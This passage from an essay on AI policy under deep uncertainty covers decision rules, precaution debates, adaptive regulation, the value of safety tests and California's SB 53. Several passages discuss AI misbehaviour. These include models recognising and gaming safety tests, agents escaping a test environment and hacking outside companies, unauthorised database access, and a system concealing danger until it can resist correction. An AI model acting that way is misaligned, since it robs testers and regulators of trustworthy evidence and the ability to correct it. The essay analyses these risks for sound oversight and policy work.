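Maximin ignores the odds completely, which seems wasteful when advisers have some idea of them. In 1989 the economists Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler proposed a rule for people who can't settle on one set of odds. They calculate each option's expected value under every set they take seriously, and choose the option whose lowest expected value is highest. Suppose the government has three advisers, whose odds appear in the same order as the scenarios:

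| | Optimist (80, 10, 10%) | Worried about AI (50, 40, 10%) | Worried about rivals (50, 10, 40%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Fast development** | 74 | 14 | 56 |
| **Conditional slowdown** | 64 | 61 | 19 |
| **Ban** | −21 | −12 | −33 |

The lowest figures are 14, 19 and −33, so the government chooses the slowdown. The rule would be the same as maximizing expected value if there were only one adviser, and the same as maximin if the government took every possible set of odds seriously.

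The result therefore depends heavily on the choice of advisers. If a fourth adviser puts the chance of a careless rival at 80 percent and the other scenarios at 10 percent each, the slowdown's lowest average falls to −41. The rule, though meant to be cautious, then favors fast development because the government has become more afraid of the rival.

Farber (2022), in *Catastrophic Uncertainty and Regulatory Impact Analysis*, recommends a less pessimistic version called α-maxmin. Officials score each option by a weighted average of its worst and best expected values, with weight α on the worst. With the first three advisers, the slowdown scores higher than fast development if α is above two thirds. Farber likes the method because officials have to decide only three things: the best case worth considering, the worst case worth considering, and how pessimistic to be.

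Farber also defends disliking unknown odds, because two models giving completely different answers suggests that nobody understands the situation and that the truth may lie outside both. *Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* (2023) argues that the precautionary principle is better justified by risk aversion than by a dislike of unknown odds. If that is right, there would still be reason for caution even if experts agreed on the probabilities.

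The weight α describes an attitude, so evidence can't show that it is wrong. Farber regards it as a value judgment that elected officials should make openly. But which cases are worth considering is partly a question of fact, on which experts may disagree.

### Searching for where a policy fails

*Robust decision-making*, which researchers at RAND developed, starts from the policies instead of the odds. Lempert (2019), in *Robust Decision Making (RDM)*, describes it as a way to use computers for better decisions rather than better predictions. Analysts go through the following steps, as Farber explains:

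1. They build a computer model of how different policies might turn out.
2. They run each policy through hundreds or even hundreds of thousands of combinations of assumptions.
3. They search the results for the conditions under which a promising policy fails.
4. They redesign the policy to cope with those conditions and test it again.

In the payoff table, the slowdown fails only against a careless rival. The government could add a clause that relaxes the limits if a rival does not slow down. Suppose the revised slowdown scores 75, 65 and 10. Its worst score is then higher than any other policy's worst score, and its largest regret is only 30. Fast development still has a higher expected value under the optimist's odds, 74 to 67.5, but the gap has narrowed. Searching for revisions like this is useful because it can produce a better option, but someone still has to show that the clause would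 work as well as these scores assume.

RAND has used robust decision-making on AI policy, but not on catastrophic risk. In *Managing AI's Economic Future*, Sytsma (2025) tested 81 combinations of incentives for and against automation in thousands of scenarios. The model separates automation that replaces human workers from automation that improves processes machines already perform. All of the best-performing combinations strongly encouraged the second kind, whether the goal was faster growth or less inequality. A separate proposal, *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (2026), suggests that governments use the method to choose which emergency capabilities to build, favoring those that are useful in many scenarios or give low-cost protection against the worst ones.

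Using the method for the one-year halt would be harder. Sytsma could vary the speed of automation within an economic model, but nobody has a comparable model of how an AI system might escape control. Analysts can also bring probabilities back in without noticing. Sytsma measures a policy partly by how often it achieves the desired outcome across scenarios. In the payoff table, fast development and the original slowdown each score above zero in two scenarios out of three. If an analyst splits "careless rival" into ten versions with the same scores, fast development succeeds in 11 scenarios out of 12 and the slowdown in two. By counting scenarios, the analyst is now treating a careless rival as very likely, even though nothing about the world has changed.

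### When precaution is reasonable

Maximin is too cautious for everyday use, since it would forbid a large gain to avoid a trivial loss. The philosopher Stephen Gardiner therefore proposed in 2006 that it is a reasonable precautionary principle only under four conditions, which AI meets to different degrees:

- *Nobody has reliable probabilities.* AI largely meets this condition, given how far apart the forecasters' estimates of extinction risk were.
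- *People care little about gains above the minimum that the cautious option guarantees.* This is doubtful for AI, because longer lives remain valuable in Jones's models even to people who are already rich.
- *The rejected options could have unacceptable results.* Fast development could, but the cautious option must also guarantee an acceptable minimum. A ban can't do that if a rival may still build a dangerous system.
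- *The feared outcomes are realistic.* This is meant to exclude far-fetched stories, and Hopster (2021) notes that another philosopher calls it an "anti-paranoia requirement". Uuk and colleagues rated loss of control "weakly plausible", which may or may not be enough.

The second and third conditions cause the most trouble. If every country obeyed a ban, the rival would no longer be a problem, but maximin would then favor the slowdown, whose worst score in the remaining two scenarios is 70. Gardiner's principle therefore supports a ban in this example only when the ban can't guarantee the safety that the principle requires. *There is no core to precaution* (2009) rejects the principle, arguing that several precautionary practices match people's intuitions better than a single rule does.

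Phillips-Robins (2022), in *Catastrophic risk, uncertainty, and agency analysis*, objects that precaution gives no guidance when there are catastrophes on both sides. AI might cure the worst diseases or destroy humanity, so both building it and refusing to build it could look reckless. A rule against anything that might lead to catastrophe would forbid all three policies in the table. Maximin avoids this problem by comparing the worst cases. But if every policy might end in extinction, the worst cases are equal and maximin can't rank the policies. The government would then have to ask which policy makes extinction least likely, so it would need probabilities again.

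### Whether precaution is coherent

The philosopher Martin Peterson argued in 2006 that precaution can't be a rule for choosing actions, because it contradicts other reasonable principles. *Is the Precautionary Principle Really Incoherent?* (Boyer-Kassem 2017) sets out the four premises of Peterson's stronger theorem, in which "fatal" means catastrophic.

1. *Precaution.* If one act is sufficiently more likely than another to have a fatal outcome, choose the other, provided the fatal outcomes are equally bad and not negligibly unlikely.
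2. *The Archimedean condition.* If a less good, non-fatal outcome becomes more likely relative to a better one, some reduction in the likelihood of a fatal outcome exactly makes up for it.
3. *Dominance.* If one act does at least as well as another in every scenario, the other is not preferable.
4. *Total order.* The decision-maker can rank all acts consistently.

Peterson proved that the four conditions cannot all hold, and would give up the first, the precaution premise. It conflicts mainly with the second, the Archimedean condition. Suppose a slowdown makes both cures and catastrophe less likely. Under the Archimedean condition, some reduction in the danger exactly balances the lost cures, so slowing down is neither better nor worse than carrying on. But under the precaution premise, a large enough difference in danger settles the choice, whatever happens to the cures.

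Boyer-Kassem replies that the theorem assumes a known list of outcomes, although many people consider precaution most important when the list is incomplete. Nobody expected the chemicals in refrigerators to damage the ozone layer, for example. Boyer-Kassem also rejects the Archimedean condition, because advocates of precaution deny that ordinary benefits can make up for a catastrophe.

The third objection is that Peterson's version of precaution accounts only for each act's most likely route to disaster. Suppose one plan for repairing a leaking nuclear plant could kill the crew in one way, with a 20 percent chance, while a second plan could kill them in six ways, each with a 5 percent chance. If at most one of the six can happen, the second plan is more dangerous, with a total risk of 30 percent. But under Peterson's premise the second plan is preferable because 5 percent is less than 20,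 a conclusion no sensible supporter of precaution would accept.

Stewart (2024), in *Deep Uncertainty and Incommensurability*, shows that similar contradictions arise even if people can't compare every probability or every value. The simplest arises from just two requirements. The first is that a higher chance of catastrophe rules an act out, while an equal chance rules out neither act. The second is that, other things being equal, people must choose the act that makes a better outcome more likely. If two AI policies have the same chance of catastrophe but one is more likely to produce a cure for cancer, the first requirement permits either policy, while the second permits only the one more likely to produce the cure.

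Supporters of precaution can avoid this contradiction by using benefits to break ties, though Stewart also extends Peterson's stronger theorem, which doesn't assume a rule about ties. The theorems show that a government can't treat catastrophe as beyond any tradeoff and also expect every increase in danger to have a compensating benefit. Subtracting countervailing risks from target risks assumes that such tradeoffs are possible, so a strict precautionary principle can't simply be added to risk-risk analysis. The theorems don't show that slowing AI is irrational.

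### When the worst cases swamp the sum

Expected value can also work poorly with extreme outcomes. Many quantities, such as people's heights, have thin tails, meaning that values far from the average are rare. Extreme values are much more common in quantities with *fat tails*. According to Phillips-Robins, the largest monthly rise in the S&P 500 share index from 1871 to 2021 was about 50 percent, but it would have been about 16 percent if monthly changes had thin tails with the same average and spread.

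The economist Martin Weitzman argued that fat tails can make the expected harm from climate change infinite, a result he called the dismal theorem. An invented example shows how. Suppose well-being is −1 ÷ c, where c is consumption and normally equals 1. This is the curvature of 2 from Jones's models. Losing 90 percent of consumption then reduces well-being by 9, losing 99 percent by 99, and losing 99.9 percent by 999. If the chances are one in 100, one in 1,000, one in 10,000 and so on, the expected losses are

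0.09 + 0.099 + 0.0999 + …

Each step adds about 0.1, so the total grows without limit, and people should then give up almost everything they have to remove the risk. If each step were a hundred times less likely than the last, rather than ten times, the total would be only about 0.1. The recommendation depends on how quickly the chance of the very worst outcomes falls, which nobody can measure.

William Nordhaus, who pioneered economic models of climate change, replied in *An Analysis of the Dismal Theorem* (2009) that the result holds only under limited conditions, in which the tail is fat enough and the harm grows without limit as consumption approaches zero. Farber quotes him as still recommending that society pay an "insurance premium" against extreme outcomes, though its size is hard to determine.

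Phillips-Robins agrees that the harm can't be infinite, since nothing is worse than extinction on this measure. But limiting the loss doesn't make the calculation reliable. In the example, the total is 0.29 if the analyst stops after three steps and 0.99 after ten. The break-even calculation for the one-year halt also imposed a limit by treating extinction as 8.3 billion deaths. It avoided an infinite answer because the analyst had decided how bad the worst case is.

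*Averting Catastrophes* (2015), by Ian Martin and Robert Pindyck, shows that assessing several catastrophes separately can also mislead. Suppose people would permanently give up 10 percent of their consumption to remove any one of five dangers, and removing each one costs 9 percent. Five separate studies would recommend removing all five.

In Martin and Pindyck's model, however, the benefits add up while the costs multiply. Let w be the share of consumption people would give up to remove a danger and τ the share it actually costs. With a curvature of 2, the best group of dangers to remove is the one with the highest value of

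[1 + the sum of w ÷ (1 − w)] ÷ [the product of 1 ÷ (1 − τ)].

Doing nothing gives a value of 1. Removing one danger gives 1.011, two gives 1.012 and three gives 1.005, but removing all five gives 0.97, which is worse than doing nothing. Each cost makes people poorer, so giving up another 9 percent hurts them more.

This matters little when protection is cheap, but a government planning a long AI halt, defenses against engineered pandemics and protection against nuclear war should assess them together if each would take a large share of national income. The example also treats the dangers as independent, although safe AI might help prevent pandemics.

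### What American regulators have to do

Circular A-4 is the White House budget office's guidance to US agencies on analyzing regulations. Under the 2003 version, an agency may present several scenarios without estimating their probabilities when scientific uncertainty is very large. Farber complains that the circular doesn't explain how to build the scenarios or what to do with the results.

Farber and Phillips-Robins both proposed changes in September 2022, in papers for the same institute. Farber wanted the circular to mention techniques such as α-maxmin and robust decision-making, and to borrow a framework from environmental impact statements, which agencies and courts already know. Agencies would explain which technique they used and why. Phillips-Robins wanted agencies to use ordinary cost-benefit analysis even for extreme risks, but to add a convincing argument in words whenever the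 result relied on a tiny chance of an enormous loss. Agencies would also report every year on the catastrophic risks relevant to their work.

Phillips-Robins and Farber disagree mainly about deep uncertainty. Phillips-Robins considers the idea incoherent in practical policymaking, arguing that every decision implies a probability. On that view, an agency considering the one-year halt should estimate how much the halt would reduce the risk. Farber would let the agency compare the best and worst cases instead. The table of advisers is a compromise because it uses estimates but shows the result for each set of odds. Officials must still choose a rule to apply to the table.

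The budget office revised the circular in November 2023, after both papers appeared. The revision was closer to Phillips-Robins's position. It described worst-case analysis that leaves out the rest of the probability distribution as of limited use. It also suggested break-even calculations, like the one for the one-year halt, for catastrophic risks.

A presidential order published in the Federal Register (2025) directed the budget office to revoke that version and reinstate the 2003 text. Cordes (2026), in *Revision of Circular A-4 Is Warranted to Reflect the Advances in Scholarship*, confirms the return to the 2003 version and considers it still useful but in need of improvement. The presidential order also requires agencies to identify at least ten existing regulations for repeal whenever they propose a new one, with exceptions that include national security. An AI safety rule outside those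 exceptions would have to meet this requirement however large the danger it addressed. The circular covers only formal regulations, so it wouldn't have required an analysis of the export-control order that held back Anthropic's models in June 2026.

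## Adaptive regulation: learning in steps

The decision rules discussed so far assume that a government chooses a policy once. It could instead take a small step, watch what happens and choose again. Under *adaptive regulation*, officials write rules that they plan from the start to revise as evidence comes in. This suits a government that can't determine how likely a catastrophe is, provided the evidence arrives in time to act on it.

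David Collingridge explained in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) why it is difficult to time regulation. While a technology is new, a government could change its course fairly cheaply but doesn't know what harm it will do. By the time the harm is clear, people and companies depend on the technology, and changing it is slow and expensive. This problem is now called the Collingridge dilemma. Collingridge recommended decisions that are easy to correct, because he didn't expect better forecasts to solve it.

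### Rules that officials expect to change

Under an adaptive version of the one-year halt, developers would report incidents and the government would pay for tests of existing models. These would supply the data for a review after six months, or sooner if there was a serious incident. To act on the review's findings, the regulator would need the authority to tighten the halt, extend it or end it early without a new law.

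McCray, Oye and Petersen (2010), in *Planned adaptation in risk regulation*, looked for American programs that work like this. They counted a program only if it included a prior commitment to reconsider the rule and a systematic effort to produce new evidence for the review. Presidents of both parties had been ordering agencies to re-examine old rules since the 1970s, but only five of the 32 candidates the researchers found, mostly in health, safety and the environment, qualified. More than half failed at the first stage, because the researchers couldn't confirm that the agency had carried out its plan or changed anything of substance. Some of the others changed rules without studying their effects, or studied the effects but didn't change the rules. The federal highway safety agency, for example, published a series of reports on how its past rules had worked, but its staff knew of no case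 in which it had used one to adjust a rule.

The most developed of the five programs sets limits on air pollution. The law requires the Environmental Protection Agency to review the science behind each limit every five years. For airborne particles, the agency at first focused on visible black smoke. When studies linked the worst health effects to smaller particles, it switched to those under 10 micrometers, and later to those under 2.5. Congress also paid for ten years of research timed to inform the coming reviews. Even in this program, the agency missed its deadlines and began several reviews only after people sued.

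Aviation reviews safety after accidents rather than on set dates. The National Transportation Safety Board keeps investigators ready to go to any civil air crash and then recommends changes. Congress made the board independent in 1975, after cargo doors failed in flight on DC-10 airliners and critics charged that the manufacturer, the Federal Aviation Administration and the White House had resisted the board's advice. The board has since issued more than 10,000 recommendations across all forms of transport, and the responsible authorities have adopted over 80 percent of them. In all five programs, the people who assess the evidence don't decide whether to change the rule, which makes it harder for officials to protect an old decision by misreading new data.

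Such programs are rare, even though hardly anyone opposes learning from experience in principle. Agencies told McCray and colleagues that their budgets barely covered writing new rules, and officials who keep changing their minds can look weak. Companies may prefer a bad rule that stays the same to a better one that upsets their plans. Bennear and Wiener (2021), in *Institutional Roles and Goals for Retrospective Regulatory Analysis*, add that reviews of old rules have several goals, including improving the rule and learning for the future, and that the institutions conducting them are often poorly suited to the goal. But permanent rules discourage learning, because nobody has much reason to pay for research on whether a decision was right if nobody plans to reopen it.

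Opponents can also exploit a review. A developer who knows the date, for example, could behave well until it has passed. In *Some Considerations in The Design of Adaptive Policies*, Morgan (2018) therefore suggests using "red teams" to look for ways to game a proposed rule. Morgan was speaking at a conference on planned adaptive regulation, which also covered self-driving cars and synthetic biology (IRGC, *Planning Adaptive Risk Regulation*, 2018).

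Some problems don't suit this approach. The Center for Progressive Reform's *Making Good Use of Adaptive Management*, which deals with natural resources, warns against it when there is only one decision to make, when the outcome is irreversible or when nobody could change the decision later. Launching a superintelligence that might kill everyone could meet all three conditions. The many smaller steps before such a launch mostly don't, and economists have tried to work out how quickly to take them.

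### Waiting, trying and capping

In the model of Acemoglu and Lensman (2023), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, AI can spread through many sectors of the economy and may or may not turn out to be disastrous. If the disaster comes, some of the sectors that have adopted AI can't switch back. People learn simply by waiting, because each year without a disaster makes one seem less likely. A sector should adopt AI once its yearly gain exceeds

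chance of a disaster that year × chance of being unable to switch back × loss if it can't.

Suppose people think it 50 percent likely that AI is disastrous, and that if it is, the disaster would strike at a rate of 10 percent a year. After ten years without a disaster their estimate falls to 27 percent, and after twenty to 12 percent. Suppose also that AI gains each sector 2 a year, and that there is an even chance a sector couldn't stop using it once disaster struck. A sector that would lose 100 if it couldn't stop should adopt AI after about four years, while one that would lose 400 should wait 22 years. Adoption is therefore gradual and starts where a disaster would do the least damage. Companies adopt AI too fast because they bear only part of the damage. If the government can't tax each sector separately, it may do better to ban AI in the most dangerous ones until the risk has fallen.

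The model also implies that people should often adopt a faster-improving technology more slowly, a result that Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) limit to cases where the possible damage is large. More capable AI does more harm if it goes wrong, and a short delay matters little when the benefits keep growing for a very long time. Bostrom's model can support moving quickly where this one supports waiting, partly because his patients are mortal and the household in this model never dies.

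Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, instead assumes that people discover a harm only by using AI, so waiting teaches them nothing. The model has two periods, and the chance of noticing a real harm in the first equals the share of possible uses in which people have adopted AI.

In an invented example, full adoption of AI brings a gain of 10 per period, but also damage of 30 per period if AI is harmful. Without learning, adoption is worthwhile if the chance of harm is below one third. The table shows the best level of adoption in the first period for a chance of harm just below and just above one third. In the laboratory rows, if AI is harmful, researchers have a 50 percent chance of discovering this before anyone adopts it.

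| How people learn | Can they withdraw AI? | Best adoption if harm is 30% likely | Best adoption if harm is 35% likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| **They don't** | Yes or no | 100% | 0% |
| **By using AI** | Yes | 100% | 100% |
| **By using AI** | No | 58% | 46% |
| **In the laboratory** | Yes | 100% | 0% |
| **In the laboratory** | No | 0% | 0% |

When AI has a 35 percent chance of being harmful and people can withdraw it, trying it loses 0.5 on average in the first period. But the trial reveals whether AI is safe, and a 65 percent chance of gaining 10 in the second period more than makes up for the loss. If people can't withdraw AI, a partial trial limits how much harmful AI remains in use. If they can learn whether AI is safe in the laboratory, they don't need a trial, so waiting for the results is better when adoption is permanent.

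Gans's argument is strongest for harms that depend on how people behave. Researchers can't easily discover in a laboratory whether students lose motivation when AI writes their essays, or how a social media algorithm changes its users over several years. The argument is much weaker for catastrophes, because it relies on people surviving the harm, noticing it and stopping. Gans mainly has in mind harms such as lost jobs, misinformation and cyberattacks.

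A regulator may not know how developers learn, or whether they are learning anything. Koh and Sanguanmoo (2024), in *Robust Technology Regulation*, look for the policy with the best guaranteed result however the learning works, which amounts to applying maximin to the learning process. That policy charges a fixed fee and lets the developer experiment freely up to a hard limit. Below the limit, the developer pays nothing extra to go further, so it has no reason to ignore bad news from its own research. If it becomes pessimistic enough to quit, the public would want it to quit too.

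The hard limit protects against "weak optimism". In the earlier release example, the gain is 10 if the system is safe and the loss is 100 if it isn't, so the public should want to continue only if the chance of harm is below about 9 percent. A developer who bears a tenth of the loss will continue at anything below 50 percent. After months without an accident, it might honestly lower its estimate from 45 percent to 20 and continue more confidently, while the public would still want it to stop. A tax on each further step doesn't reliably prevent this. When harms are rare and extreme, there can be no accidents until the disaster. The regulator can raise the limit, but only as its own evidence improves, so it needs its own experts.

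*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) combines learning by waiting with learning by doing. The best guarantee then comes from a cap on how far developers can scale up in each period, which the regulator adjusts as it learns. A developer that goes slower than the cap does no harm, because it keeps the option to stop if bad news arrives, which the public values at least as much as the developer does. Among policies with this guarantee, only the adjustable cap is *time-consistent*, meaning that the regulator never has reason to replace it partway through.

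They think the 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause on giant AI experiments looks premature in hindsight, because more powerful systems had not caused significant harm and building them had taught people a great deal. They wrote this in June 2026, a month before OpenAI disclosed that its agents had hacked outside companies. A developer suffering from weak optimism would also observe a lack of serious harm. Their theorem doesn't specify where the cap should be or how to enforce it. It also covers only a single developer, so it can't show whether a cap would survive competition from a foreign rival.

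These models differ on speed mainly because they make different assumptions about where knowledge comes from, who has it and whether people can undo a mistake. Those conditions vary from one AI risk to another. If an AI system gives poor medical advice, its faults show up in use and its developer can withdraw it, which favors a quick trial. Nobody can withdraw published weights, so laboratory tests should come before release. If a system could kill everyone, people could not learn from seeing that harm in use, because they would not survive it.

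### What a passed test is worth

If learning from use is too dangerous, the regulator has to rely on tests. Bostrom adds a simple test to his timing model. In the model, when a system capable of superintelligence first exists, its risk of causing catastrophe is equally likely to be 1, 5, 20, 50, 80, 95 or 99 percent, so the average risk is 50 percent. A system with risk r passes a test with probability 1 − r, so a system with a 95 percent risk passes 5 percent of the time.

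A pass doesn't make the system any safer, but it makes the safer possibilities more likely. After n passes in a row, the average risk is

Σ r(1 − r)ⁿ ÷ Σ (1 − r)ⁿ,

where both sums run over the seven possible risks. One pass lowers it to about 20 percent and two passes to about 12 percent. In Bostrom's version, a new test takes place each time safety work has removed another fifth of the risk. Counting one such improvement between the two tests lowers the figure only slightly more, to 11 percent.

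Now suppose that dangerous systems can recognize the test and behave well while it lasts. If every system with a risk of 50 percent or more passes nine times out of ten, the results look like this:

| Passes in a row | Average risk, honest test | Average risk, gamed test |
|---|---|---|
| **0** | 50% | 50% |
| **1** | 20% | 49% |
| **2** | 12% | 49% |
| **10** | 4% | 40% |

Even ten passes on the gamed test are less reassuring than one pass on the ungamed test. A failure on the gamed test is also less informative. It raises the average risk to only 56 percent, compared with 80 percent on the ungamed test, because safe systems account for more of the failures.

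A government that launches any system after a single pass would cause a catastrophe in about 10 percent of the cases tested if the test isn't gamed and 45 percent if it is, which is hardly better than launching without a test. In practice, a gamed test could be worse than none, because a government with no test may refuse to launch at a risk of 50 percent, while one that trusts a gamed test believes that the risk after a pass is 20 percent. The figures in both columns also depend on the tests being independent. If the same blind spot affects every test, ten passes provide little more evidence of safety than one.

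Bostrom concludes that a government should choose a policy for responding to tests instead of a launch date, because a policy lets it launch early if the system keeps passing and wait if it keeps failing. He adds that the tests are valuable only if the people in charge let the results change their decision. His model assumes that they do and that the system can't game the tests. Some frontier models already behave better when they recognize a test, so the honest column describes what testers are trying to achieve but can't yet promise.

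### Company promises and California's law

Several AI developers have written adaptive rules for themselves. In an *if-then commitment*, a company says what it will do if its models reach a certain capability, without having to predict when they will. For example, if a model can give real help to an amateur building a biological weapon, the company won't release it without specified safeguards. Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, in 2023, included a promise to pause training if its models' abilities advanced faster than its safety measures.

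In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its commitments to pause unilaterally. The organizers of a November statement against the company cited this decision, according to The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026). As in the race model, a company that stops alone may lose its lead, and it would have to stop just when its newest model is most valuable. It can also change its commitment before the condition for pausing is met. An outside regulator could apply the same condition to all domestic developers at once, so none would fall behind another by complying.

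An if-then rule also fails if nobody notices that its condition has been met. METR, an independent group that evaluates AI models, examined this problem in its October 2026 *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Anthropic had claimed that, as of July, its models' misalignment posed a low risk of catastrophic harm. METR's best guess was that the claim was right, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough, and less because of safeguards or alignment training. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and wasn't confident that the methods behind it would detect a higher risk.

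The finding of low risk is reassuring about those models, but their limited capability will stop being a reason for reassurance as models improve. The doubt about detection matters more for adaptive regulation, because a rule that tightens when risk rises works only if someone measures the rise. The review also shows why outsiders need access. METR saw examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, and these led METR to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

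California's SB 53 requires some disclosure. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report by Scott Singer and others, describes the law as a response to an "evidence dilemma" similar to Collingridge's. Acting early may entrench bad policy, and acting late may leave people exposed. The law leaves companies to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence for it, but gives public bodies ways to check what they say. New York and Illinois have adopted similar frameworks.

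In the year after the law passed, some of the risks it addresses materialized. The Carnegie report notes that models found and exploited unknown software flaws and gained unauthorized access to outside databases. It recommends that California strengthen independent testing, ensure the government gets enough information about serious incidents, and prepare for AI that fully automates AI research. It is too early to judge the law by its results, because it took effect only in January 2026 and officials are still deciding basic matters such as how detailed the companies' frameworks must be.

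By the standard of McCray and colleagues, SB 53 is stronger on learning than on changing. It produces evidence, but it doesn't let the state stop a dangerous model, and it doesn't require anyone to revisit the thresholds in deaths and dollars. Its whistleblower protection is also narrow. According to *Radical Optionality* (Winter and Bullock, 2026), it covers only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address catastrophic risks, so an engineer who happens to discover a danger may have to rely on other laws.

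### Building the capacity to regulate first

Winter and Bullock want governments to prepare for regulation before they regulate heavily. They would require developers to report on their models, let auditors check the reports, protect whistleblowers, hire technical experts and help companies guard model weights against theft. They think governments should spend almost without limit on this, because even a 5 percent chance of making the arrival of such an important technology go better would justify the money. The approach is appealing for its quasi-option value, since it keeps choices open while placing little burden on developers. It also takes time, and a government can't recruit scarce experts or set up secure testing in the middle of an emergency.

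Winter and Bullock oppose adopting strict rules now because governments are bad at predicting technology. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. Within months the Chinese company DeepSeek released a leading reasoning model built on a base model whose final training run apparently cost less than $6 million. Winter and Bullock would let an agency update such definitions, because changing a figure in a statute takes a new law. They would also use if-then rules, which take effect only if a specified danger appears.

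Dean Ball, a policy analyst who has since joined OpenAI, would rely less on government. Winter and Bullock report that he thinks private governance should matter "just as much, if not more than" laws and regulations. In his plan, private bodies regulate developers and a government office checks that those bodies are competent. The argument for holding back on public rules is that early ones would rest on guesses and be hard to repeal, while private standards can change as people learn. Winter and Bullock mostly agree for now, but note that the plan still needs a capable government office to supervise the private regulators. Those regulators might also compete for clients by being lenient, which would make supervising them harder.

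Critics of capacity-building worry that a government with better tools will find reasons to use them. Winter and Bullock answer that the tools they propose mostly gather information, and that they leave out broader emergency powers because officials could abuse them. That makes their plan safer, but a well-informed agency could conclude that a model is dangerous and have no legal power to stop it. Only 27 bills became law in 2023, so a new statute might not arrive in time. When the Trump administration held back two models in June 2026, it had to use an export-control order. A narrow if-then power, which Congress debates in advance and courts can review, would be better than improvising with existing laws or passing a general emergency law.

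Geoffrey Irving warned in TIME in October 2026 that the most important answers about AI may come too late. His warning applies to every version of this strategy, because more staff and better reports help only if there is evidence to find. If the decisive evidence about a superintelligent system comes from running it, a government that waits for clear danger has in effect decided not to act. Winter and Bullock accept that governments must start building capacity before the danger is obvious. The same reasoning can apply to restrictions, at least on irreversible steps.

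Preparation is still useful despite Irving's warning. Evidence of many lesser dangers appears early, and a prepared government can also respond to a lack of evidence, for instance by refusing to let a developer proceed until there is a convincing test. But to do this, the government has to decide beforehand that missing evidence counts against the developer.

### Whether the warning comes in time

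Adaptive regulation prevents a catastrophe only if a smaller failure warns people first, the warning comes early enough and somebody acts on it. If each of these has a 70 percent chance, given the ones before it, the whole chain works only

0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 ≈ 34 percent

of the time. A perfect early-warning system that still left a 70 percent chance of action would raise this only to 70 percent.

*Survivable warnings.* Air crash investigators can learn from one crash because other planes keep flying. AI has also produced survivable warnings, such as the agents that broke out of OpenAI's test environment. But small failures may not resemble the large one. A system that understands it is under observation might cause no trouble until it is powerful enough to resist correction, so a long clean record would not be reassuring. In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, time without a disaster is evidence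 of safety because a disastrous technology has the same chance of revealing itself every year, an assumption that fails for a system that can choose when to do so.

A five-year review works for air pollution because the chemistry of soot doesn't change between reviews, but AI can change a great deal in that time. If the computing power needed for a given level of performance halves every eight months, as in the estimate that Carlsmith cites, it falls nearly threefold in one year and about 180-fold in five. A rule that applies only above a fixed amount of computing power would, long before a five-year review, miss many models as capable as those it was written to cover. Even an annual review could be too slow, so an adaptive rule for AI needs reviews triggered by incidents and test results as well as by dates.

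The FDA took four years to get the drug Makena off the market after a large trial found no benefit, even though the result was clear and the agency had the legal authority to act. An AI regulator would often have weaker evidence and face a stronger industry. Writing the response into the rule in advance helps, because it then takes effect unless officials decide to stop it. This also lets companies plan, which addresses one of their usual complaints about changing rules.

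The rule must also specify what happens when the evidence is unclear. If people can notice and reverse a harm, regulators may learn the most and delay the fewest benefits by letting developers continue until something goes wrong. If a step could end in an irreversible catastrophe, the absence of problems so far is much weaker evidence of safety, and it makes more sense to keep the limit until tests give a positive reason to raise it. This is close to pre-release approval, though it would apply only to the most dangerous steps. If nobody develops such a test, the limit becomes a long halt, so the government also needs to fund the search for one and keep checking whether that search is making progress.
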